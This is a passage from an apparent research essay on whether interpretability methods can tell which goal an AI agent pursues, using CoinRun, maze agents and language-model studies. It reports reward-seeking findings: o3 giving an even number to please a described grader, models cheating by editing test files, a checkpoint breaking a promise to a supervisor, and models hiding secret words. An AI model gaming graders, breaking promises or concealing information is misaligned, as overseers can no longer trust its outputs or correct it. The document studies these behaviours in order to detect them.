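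SAEs are more promising for networks that have processed data where the two features appear separately. A language model's training text often mentions trees without sidewalks, so an SAE trained on that text could learn a "tree" feature without anyone labelling a tree. A researcher could then check whether that feature is active in a narrower setting where trees and sidewalks always occur together. However, the features may not carry over cleanly. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 and found no pairs that violated a version of the condition on the kind of text used to train it, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

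### Predictors pushed to disagree

If several predictors fit the labelled data equally well, one can collect a few and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One classifier could classify by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is wanted.

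Their method trains a network with a shared body and two or more outputs, or heads. Every head has to predict the labels of the ordinary data. On a second set of data, which has no labels, training pushes the heads' predictions to be statistically independent. For two heads $f_1$ and $f_2$, the main part of the objective is

$$L(f_1)+L(f_2)+\lambda\, I\big(f_1(x);f_2(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on the labelled data and $I$ is the mutual information between the two predictions on the unlabelled data. (An optional term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything there.) Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head could disagree with another everywhere on the new data just by inverting its answers, while using the same feature.

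One way to choose a head is to request labels for the unlabelled examples where the heads disagree most. Another is for a person to look at which part of a picture each head relies on, which can work even on a picture from the ordinary data.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds with the exceptions removed from the labelled data, so that bird and background always matched there, while the unlabelled pictures included mismatches. On the worst combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two networks not trained to disagree. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and one label was enough to find the better head even though digit and vehicle coincided completely in the labelled data.

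The mismatches in the unlabelled data are essential. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often digit and vehicle matched in the unlabelled pictures, and explain why accuracy must fall to chance as they come to match every time. For CoinRun one can see this from the objective. If the unlabelled data are also ordinary levels and both heads are right about every state, then $f_1=f_2=y$, where $y$ is the common label, and

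$$I(f_1;f_2)=H(y).$$

The mutual information equals the uncertainty about the label, whichever features the heads use. The objective is the same whether both heads follow the end or one follows the end and the other follows the coin.

Even when the unlabelled data contains mismatches, success depends on how often they occur. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when digit and vehicle were unrelated in that data, and a rival method worked best when they were always mismatched. A method's performance could drop by up to 30 percentage points at other mismatch rates. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining lowered performance by up to 20 points, and training more than two heads didn't meaningfully help.

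Someone could apply the same idea to probes by fitting two of them to the 99% data from ordinary levels and training them to be independent on unlabelled activations from levels with moved coins. If the activations contain both features, one probe should follow the coin and the other the end of the level, and one labelled frame would show which is which. Trinh and colleagues suspect that their agent has no coin feature, in which case the second probe would have to find something else. Even if both features were found, this method would not show which one the agent pursues.

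### One bit of human choice in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues used a form of diversification on CoinRun in 2023. Their agent first trained with rewards on ordinary levels. It then played 50 new levels without rewards, with the coin in random places, moving mostly to the right and storing the pictures from the first 50 time steps. An algorithm compared the stored pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

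A person could then look at two pictures, each of which scored highly under one hypothesis, and provide a single bit of information by picking the one that showed success. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tried a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The table adds both results to the earlier ones for the script and the standard agent, all from 50,000 levels with random coin positions.

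| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the chosen hypothesis | 71.70% |

With so many levels, chance can't explain the differences between the rows. Some of the gain might come from the extra practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent didn't get. But in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the new agent went back for the coin, which is hard to explain by better running and jumping. The new agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it produced the two hypotheses or how often it would find the right ones in other games.

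If the result holds up, the labels needed from the new levels can shrink to one bit. The 50 unlabeled levels were still separating data, however. If the coin had been at the end in all 50, the algorithm could not have used the pictures to separate the two hypotheses, and the person would have had nothing to choose between. One bit was also enough only because there were two candidates. Choosing among $K$ takes $\log_2 K$ bits, and, as Benoit and colleagues note of diversification in general, no choice can help if the right hypothesis is missing from the list.

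The bit also indicated which goal the designers wanted, not which goal the agent had. The algorithm built its hypotheses from pictures and rewards, without examining what the standard agent pursued. If that agent had been a perfect coin-seeker, the algorithm would have produced the same two hypotheses from the same pictures, and the person would have made the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues then used the chosen hypothesis to train the agent towards the coin. That may be enough for a designer who can still retrain the agent. Finding out which of the two goals an existing network has would require getting the bit from the network itself, for example from its moves on a level where the two hypotheses call for different moves.

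## Interventions on activations as a source of labels

A researcher can also get the label without building a new level, by pausing the agent partway through an ordinary level and changing its activations. Suppose one activation encodes the coin's position and another encodes the wall's. The researcher changes the coin activation, holds the wall activation fixed, lets the later layers run as usual and observes where the agent heads. The label is "pursues the coin" if the agent turns round and "pursues the end" if it keeps going.

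This answers the objection that the labels come from the researcher, because they now come from the network's own move. The proof that no decoder can tell the coin network from the wall network also does not apply, because it covers only activations recorded on ordinary levels, and an edit makes the later layers compute something they never computed on those levels.

For an ordinary level with the coin at 59 and the wall at 60, the table gives the target that each network runs to after an edit. The third network is new and heads for the coin's position wherever the wall is.

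| Network | Coin activation lowered to 25 | Wall activation lowered to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall network, $t=x_w-1$ | 59 | 25 |
| Coin network, $t=x_w-1-u$ | 25 | 25 |
| Coin-only network, $t=x_c$ | 25 | 59 |

Without an edit, all three run to 59. Lowering the coin activation in the coin network raises the silent unit $u$ from 0 to 34, a change that recordings from ordinary levels could not show.

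### Which activation is which

To use the column headings, the researcher must already know which activation encodes the coin and which encodes the wall. On ordinary levels the two activations, A and B, always differ by the same constant, so a probe for the coin's position can read either one equally well. If lowering A redirects the agent and lowering B does not, the agent could be the coin-only network, with A encoding the coin, or the wall network, with A encoding the wall. The edit shows that the agent follows A, but the label "coin" is again the researcher's assumption.

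The coin network is an exception, because lowering either activation redirects the agent. The agent evidently runs to the coin or the wall, whichever comes first. Since a coin can't lie beyond the wall, the agent will run to the coin. The researcher needs to know only that one activation encodes the coin and the other the wall, not which is which.

Otherwise, the researcher can move the coin in a picture and see whether A or B changes. The edited picture is separating data, but its label is only the coin's position, which the researcher already knows. Labelling it doesn't require knowing the agent's goal or having the agent play the level. Ordinary play may also provide a few such pictures, since a centred view shows the coin shortly before it shows the wall. A researcher could use those frames to identify the coin activation, then edit it to represent the coin as far from the wall. A few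 frames would then be enough to test the goal, provided the same activation still encodes the coin's position when the coin is far away.

*Understanding RL Vision* describes a similar edit for other objects. The researchers identified features on ordinary CoinRun levels, then changed the weights so that later layers no longer received one of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. The buzzsaw feature is easier to isolate than a coin feature because buzzsaws appear in many places on ordinary levels, while the coin is always next to the wall.

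### The cheese channels

Mini and colleagues tried interventions of this kind on the maze network, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers placed the cheese in different parts of a maze, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels with positive activations where the cheese was.

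To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze while copying in the 11 channels from another. They checked the most likely move at the decision square, where the two paths divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels affected the move only through the cheese's position, the 11% should have been close to zero, so the channels probably carry other information too.

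As a control, the researchers also copied 11 randomly chosen channels. The table shows the average change in the network's move probabilities across 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese's position differed. The gap is small, and somewhat smaller than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels encoded only that position. But these figures average over every open square, and the cheese's position may hardly matter at most of them, so the test at decision squares is more informative.

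They also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

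Setting an activation to +5.5 requires no unusual maze, but the researchers had already used data that separates the two goals when they chose the channels by looking at mazes with the cheese moved. They used such data again when they copied activations from such mazes and tested the result at squares where the two goals call for different moves. Since training had put the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, they might have noticed some of the channels on training mazes alone. But if the cheese had always been in the corner square, as the coin is always at the end of a CoinRun level, a channel for the cheese and a channel for the corner would have looked the same on every training maze.

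### A belief about the cheese

One reader objected that channel 55 might represent a belief about where the cheese is rather than a motive for going there, since moving the cheese should change that belief. The researchers replied that any motive must ultimately consist of parts that are not motives, and that one way to redirect the agent's pursuit of cheese is to change where it believes the cheese is.

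Their other results fit the reader's description quite well. When they copied the channels from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the training region. They also calculated a "cheese vector", the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations with the cheese removed. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the vector did not change that likelihood. This makes sense if the vector encodes the cheese's presence, which the network has already registered, but would be surprising if it encoded the strength of a desire for cheese.

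The proposal only requires editing the agent's belief about where the coin is and seeing what the agent does. But if the edit works, it has roughly the same effect as moving the coin in the picture, which is easy to do in a game. Editing activations is more useful when nobody can produce the picture needed.

Researchers have also edited features that are closer to motives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used vectors from probes to change the plans of an agent that pushes boxes, making it take a long path where it would normally take a short one. But even a perfect reading of a plan wouldn't distinguish the two goals on an ordinary CoinRun level, because a plan to reach the coin and a plan to reach the end of the level consist of the same moves.

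### Choosing directions on ordinary levels

The first attempt to interpret a CoinRun agent that ignores moved coins shows how the choice of activations can affect the result. jbkjr and Langosco used the network and tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. The tools select the activation directions that contribute most to the network's value estimate, then calculate each direction's contribution in a given frame. The coin contributed positively to the estimate on ordinary levels, but generally not on levels where it had been moved.

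In the comment on their post, Hilton also pointed out that they had used the altered levels both to select the directions and to calculate the contributions, and asked what would happen if they selected the directions on the original levels and calculated the contributions on the altered ones. The coin direction might still contribute something on the altered levels, but too little for the tools to select it there.

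Hilton's test could have shown whether a coin direction still mattered a little or no longer mattered at all. It could also have tested whether "coin" was the right name. A direction that is active when the coin is in view on ordinary levels may respond to the coin, to the wall behind it, or only to the two together. Measuring the same direction's activation on the altered levels would show which of these it responds to. Selecting new directions on the altered levels does not show this, because they may differ from those active on ordinary levels.

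Hilton also warned that the tools can be misleading because they illustrate a direction with the frames that activate it most strongly. Every example frame for one direction contained a buzzsaw, but the direction was often active for platforms without buzzsaws.

### Gradients as very small separating cases

The tools calculate these contributions from gradients, which a researcher can compute on an ordinary level without moving anything. The gradient with respect to the coin's position is the rate at which the output would change if the coin moved slightly while the wall stayed in place. It therefore serves as a case that separates the coin from the wall, but only by an infinitesimal distance.

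*Understanding RL Vision* gives a toy example of what gradients might reveal. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Similarly, an agent's target could be any mixture

$$t=\alpha x_c+(1-\alpha)(x_w-k).$$

On ordinary levels, $x_c=x_w-k$, so the agent runs to the same place whatever $\alpha$ is. But the gradient with respect to $x_c$ is $\alpha$, which can't be inferred from the agent's moves on these levels.

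Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general result of this kind. If the data vary in only a few of the many possible directions, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any gradients one likes. In one of their examples, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. Since

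$$0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}=0,$$

adding 1,000 times the left-hand side changes no decision. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so gender looks unimportant.

Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. This would make explanations harder to manipulate, but in CoinRun it would remove the information that separates the two goals, because the coin and the wall can only move together on ordinary levels. If both move by one unit, the target moves by $\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1$, whatever $\alpha$ is.

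The full gradient can still be misleading, because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one. In the coin network, $u$ is exactly at its threshold on ordinary levels, where standard software treats its slope as zero. The computed gradient is therefore 0 for the coin and 1 for the wall, as in the wall network. Lowering the coin activation by 1 would reveal the difference between the networks. If the unit became active only when the coin was more than 5 units from its usual place, an edit of 1 would be too small.

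jbkjr and Langosco saw a similar mismatch in a real network. The coin contributed positively to the value estimate on ordinary levels, but the same network, whose value estimate doesn't choose its moves, ran past moved coins. The tools used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a sufficiently rich class of networks, integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Plain gradients are reliable for infinitesimal changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs, which in CoinRun would include pictures with the coin moved.

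### Activations that no ordinary level produces

Larger edits avoid the limits of gradients, but they put the network in a state that no ordinary level produces. On every ordinary level, $x_c=x_w-k$, and changing one position while holding the other fixed breaks this equation. This is unavoidable, because an edit that preserved the equation wouldn't separate the coin from the end.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. For example, an intervention may take some coordinates from one natural set of activations and the rest from another. The paper proves that some of these combinations will be unnatural unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For the coin and the wall, filling a box would mean that every coin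 position occurs with every wall position, so the data would already separate them.

Unnatural activations can switch on "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two classes of input, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the output to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the entire score for A comes from a unit that no natural input activates, so the change in output doesn't confirm that the network uses this difference to recognise A.

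The silent unit in the coin network is also a hidden pathway by this definition. Activating it would mislead a researcher studying how the agent plays ordinary levels, but a researcher trying to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves needs to find that unit. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim being tested. But an edit could also activate a unit that would stay silent on every real level, including those with moved coins, and the agent's response to the edit doesn't show which kind of unit caused it.

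Grant and colleagues discuss one safeguard, which replaces the edited activations with the nearest weighted average of natural ones. If the natural activations all come from ordinary levels, this would undo the edit, because any weighted average of states with $x_c=x_w-k$ also satisfies that equation. The safeguard could preserve the separation only if the natural activations included some from levels where the coin had been moved.

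Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect such failures. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways were silent on every test prompt. They applied several kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations that produces the expected answer when copied from one run to another. When this method was trained on models whose hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on those pathways.

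The distance between edited and natural activations did not reliably distinguish these false successes from genuine ones. On the same task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

The results for unmodified models are more encouraging, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes from planted pathways that kept each neuron within its usual range, so it could have missed similar pathways in the unmodified models. The low rate also may not carry over to CoinRun, because the test prompts included natural examples of both values of the feature under test, such as singular and plural subjects, whereas ordinary CoinRun levels contain no coins far from the wall.

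Liu and Chen's results are also a reason not to choose activations by searching for those that make the agent turn towards an edited coin, since the search could find a pathway that real levels never activate. Mini and colleagues chose their channels more safely, by looking at what the activations tracked, although they adjusted the size of their edits to steer the mouse better.

Copying more of the activations from a real run makes the edited state more natural. Arghal and colleagues redirected their language model by copying all layers. In a control where the same move was best in both runs, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases, so copying did not simply disrupt the model. But copying every layer from a run with the goal in a different place requires doing that run first, and the model's move in it already tests whether the model follows the goal.

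## Labels borrowed from beliefs, language and other models

Editing an activation reveals an agent's goal only if the researcher knows what the activation encodes, and ordinary levels can't show this for two features that always change together. A language model playing a text version of CoinRun would give the researcher more evidence, because its earlier training text describes coins in pockets and fountains, and races and roads that end without a coin.

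### Directions from language

The researcher could write 400 short passages that vary whether a character picks up a coin and whether the character reaches the end of something, with 100 passages for each of the four combinations. The labels "coin reached" and "end reached" then differ in half of the passages, so probes fitted to them will also differ. The researcher can apply both probes to activations from the game, where the coin is always at the end.

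Both probes should respond at the moment of success, because both statements are true then. Their readings therefore can't show which goal the agent pursues. But if an edit shows that the agent follows activation A, the probes from the passages may show whether A encodes the coin or the end.

This works only if the model represents the coin in the game along nearly the same direction as in the passages. Take the earlier example in which reaching the coin adds 1 to one activation and reaching the end adds 3 to another. Suppose the coin direction from the passages is tilted towards the end by an angle $\theta$. At a success on an ordinary level, its reading is

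$$\cos\theta+3\sin\theta,$$

where the first term comes from the coin and the second from the end. The two are equal when $\tan\theta=1/3$, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the correct one would thus respond as strongly to the end as to the coin, and the researcher couldn't detect this on ordinary levels.

Such a tilt is a realistic worry, because some lie-detection probes fitted to plain true and false statements tracked compliance with instructions in other settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that large amounts of reinforcement learning could give a model concepts that ordinary text describes poorly. It adds that the match might become easier as models grow, because larger models tend to have more general representations.

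The AI company Anthropic has related findings about graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs in training. In its model Claude Fable 5, linear probes distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those harder to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the activations against the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that the model used the representation. It doesn't show that the model was pursuing the grader's approval, because a programmer who only wants to write working code also pays attention to the tests.

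Passages like these can meet the first two of the three conditions for separating data, because the two labels differ and the writer of each passage knows both. It is uncertain whether the model uses the same mechanism in the game. The labels also still describe the world, so the researcher needs another test for the goal.

### Two goals that coincide under a good grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised such a test for language models. A model might try to do what its developers intend, or whatever the grader rewards. Both goals lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers cite the CoinRun agent as a well-known example of the same problem. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

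*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Putting the conflict in the prompt is an obvious but unreliable way to separate the two goals, because a model may not believe the prompt or may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers had meant the prompt to separate the two goals, but in the model's view they still coincided.

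Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning (further training). They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as if the belief were true. The beliefs concerned trivial matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a for-loop. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't imitate a behaviour it had read about.

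### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts writing more of them. Its goal may be the grader's approval, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may just have primed it to write them.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Models loyal to other parties shifted by about the same amount, whichever party the documents were about, so the size of the shift could not identify a model's loyalty.

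They solved this by teaching two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Let $r_1$ be the share of the first copy's outputs that have feature $f$, and $r_2$ the same share for the second copy. What Højmark and colleagues call the "grader gap" is then the difference

$$r_1-r_2.$$

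The table shows what three idealised models would do if $f$ is the use of comprehensions.

| What the model follows | Comprehensions in first copy | Comprehensions in second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The developer | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The text given to both copies covered comprehensions and loops equally, so the effect of merely mentioning either one should roughly cancel out. Højmark and colleagues measured most comparisons as differences in log-odds rather than percentages, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

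### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly favoured whichever of the three each version was trained to please. For example, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points for the version trained to please the grader.

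On the three other coding evaluations, the version loyal to users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and that this version had learned its loyalty least well. Even so, its gaps had moved towards the user compared with the original model's. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more reliable than the sign of a single gap.

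A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with rewards for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the unmodified version. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the increases suggest a broader tendency to favour what graders reward. Redwood had also formed the impression that the first model had become more reward-seeking than the second.

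### The trend in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other authority was the user, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the growth was not just a greater responsiveness to documents about authorities. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two, and the evidence comes from a single training run.

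They also tested promise-breaking, which is more serious than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

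| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%. It usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task done. In the early checkpoint, both rates fell well below the rate before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

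### Behaviour, not activations

The grader gap is a test of behaviour, much like moving the coin. It counts loops, quotation marks and broken promises, and doesn't decode anything from the model's activations. Unlike in the coin test, the researchers changed only what the model believed about the situation, not the situation itself. This is useful when nobody can build a convincing situation in which the grader and the developers disagree.

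The method meets the first two conditions well. The two goals call for different outputs, provided the model recalls the documents, and the model's own choices supply the labels. It is harder to know whether the fine-tuned copy works the same way as the original. Fine-tuning on the documents weakened the loyalties it was meant to reveal, but did not replace them. The three loyal versions of gpt-oss-120b acted on their loyalty in 67% to 72% of held-out cases before this fine-tuning and 37% to 46% afterwards, though each still favoured its own authority about three times as often as either of the others.

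The gap also doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval only to prevent further training from changing some other goal. Both would do what the grader rewards while being graded, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

### Decoders trained across many networks

A measurement of this kind labels each model with its goal. With enough labelled models, a researcher could train a decoder on pairs $(H_i,g_i)$, where $H_i$ is a set of activations from network $i$ on ordinary levels and $g_i$ is that network's goal. The argument from identical labels does not apply here, because $g_i$ can differ between two networks even if they play the same levels. The decoder would still fail on the coin network and the wall network, whose activations are the same on every ordinary level, but it could work on networks whose activations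 differ systematically with their goals.

A researcher can get labels by training some agents with coins in random places and others with a reward at the wall. The goals of these agents are fairly certain, but they trained on levels where the two goals required different behaviour, and the suspect agent did not. A decoder might learn to recognise the reliable coin detector that such training produces, which the suspect agent may lack whatever its goal.

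It is better to train many agents on ordinary levels from different random seeds, then move the coin to see what each one pursues. The agents used to fit the decoder would then resemble the agent under investigation. But nearly all of them may have the same goal, and a rare exception, like the one among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents, is not enough to fit a decoder.

The decoder also needs to be tested on networks whose activations were not used to fit it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fitted probes to identify which of five secret words a language model had learned to hide. The probes were almost perfect, but activations from the same models appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting the individual models rather than the words.

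### A null result on small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to build such a decoder directly, using up to 1,000 small networks. Each network learned one of two tasks. Both tasks required telling apart points from two bell-shaped clusters, but the clusters had different centres and spreads in each task. Once there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier of the raw weights identified the task better than chance. They attribute this to the many ways a network can implement one goal, and conclude that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable.

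That seems too strong. They describe the networks as linear, and a linear network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=w_2^{\top}W_1x,$$

where $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $w_2$ the weights out of them. If one reverses the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit, the function stays the same. With the usual random starting weights, both versions are equally likely. Across many networks, each of these weights therefore averages zero for either task, and a linear classifier has very little to go on. The product $w_2^{\top}W_1$, however, gives the direction of the boundary between the clusters, which would probably reveal the task. A nonlinear classifier could in principle learn to compute this product, but up to 1,000 examples may be too few. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that their classifiers' inductive bias may explain the result.

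The experiment also didn't use activations. Running all the networks on the same few inputs would probably have distinguished the tasks, since the tasks did not coincide. The result is a good reason not to feed raw weights from unrelated networks into a standard classifier, but it provides little evidence about whether activations can reveal a goal.

### A label for how a model was trained

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with activations, but their label wasn't the content of a goal. They wanted to measure how goal-directed a policy is, and proposed the ratio

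$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{dense rewards})}.$$

The numerator is the probability of getting policy $\pi$ by optimising a random sparse reward function, one that is close to zero almost everywhere. The denominator is the same probability for a random reward function with rewards everywhere. The idea is that sparse rewards require an agent to plan further ahead.

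For language models they used a looser version. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, some with a sparse training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) per text and others with a signal from every token. They then trained a classifier to use a copy's activations to predict which kind it was. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, the classifier's "sparse" scores were highest for those trained on one token per text, lower for those trained on ten and lowest for those trained on every token.

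So activations can carry a trace of the training method that transfers to new data. But a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker would get the same label if both were trained on one reward per level. It is also unclear whether training a model on one token per text makes it more goal-directed, and Rajcic and Søgaard object to equating this kind of training with goal-directedness.

### Activation oracles

A decoder could also answer questions in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to do this. An activation oracle receives a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", along with activations from another copy of the same model, which are inserted at placeholder positions in its prompt.

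The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the recorded activations. Although all the training activations came from the original model, the oracles also recovered some information from fine-tuned models. In one test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, and the best earlier method that examined the models' internals named it in 4%.

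An oracle is thus closer to the directions from language than to a decoder trained across many networks, because it learns from a single model in many situations and nobody labels that model's goals. Its training also has two targets that coincide. If a model is instructed to talk like a pirate, an oracle can answer correctly by reading the model's goal from the activations, or by reconstructing the instructions from the activations and answering from those. This closely resembles the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator in the SmartVault story.

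*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls the second strategy "text inversion" and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it. The same study found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and confidently false when the questions required detail. But text inversion can't explain every success. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open-weight models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

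Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove the coincidence from the training data. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations recorded there, which makes it a separating case for text inversion. Replacing the old questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310 (guessing scores 0), and further changes raised it to 0.435. But they call the gains in capability marginal, and the improved oracles still often make things up.

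One recommended remedy is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it is given at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the items. It would not help when a proxy always coincides with the goal in training, since an oracle that had learned to label the end of the level "the coin" would presumably do so all ten times.

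### What stays constant in training

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles read a model worst after training on that model's own activations. They trained oracles on models that each hid one word, such as "leaf" or "moon". For models that freely gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints.

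Each oracle had trouble reading the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model had trouble with "leaf" but could read "moon", and the reverse was true of an oracle trained on a moon model. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but didn't report it. This is probably because the word was present throughout training, so it never helped to tell one answer from another. An agent's goal may be just as constant, so an oracle trained only on that agent could learn to leave the goal out.

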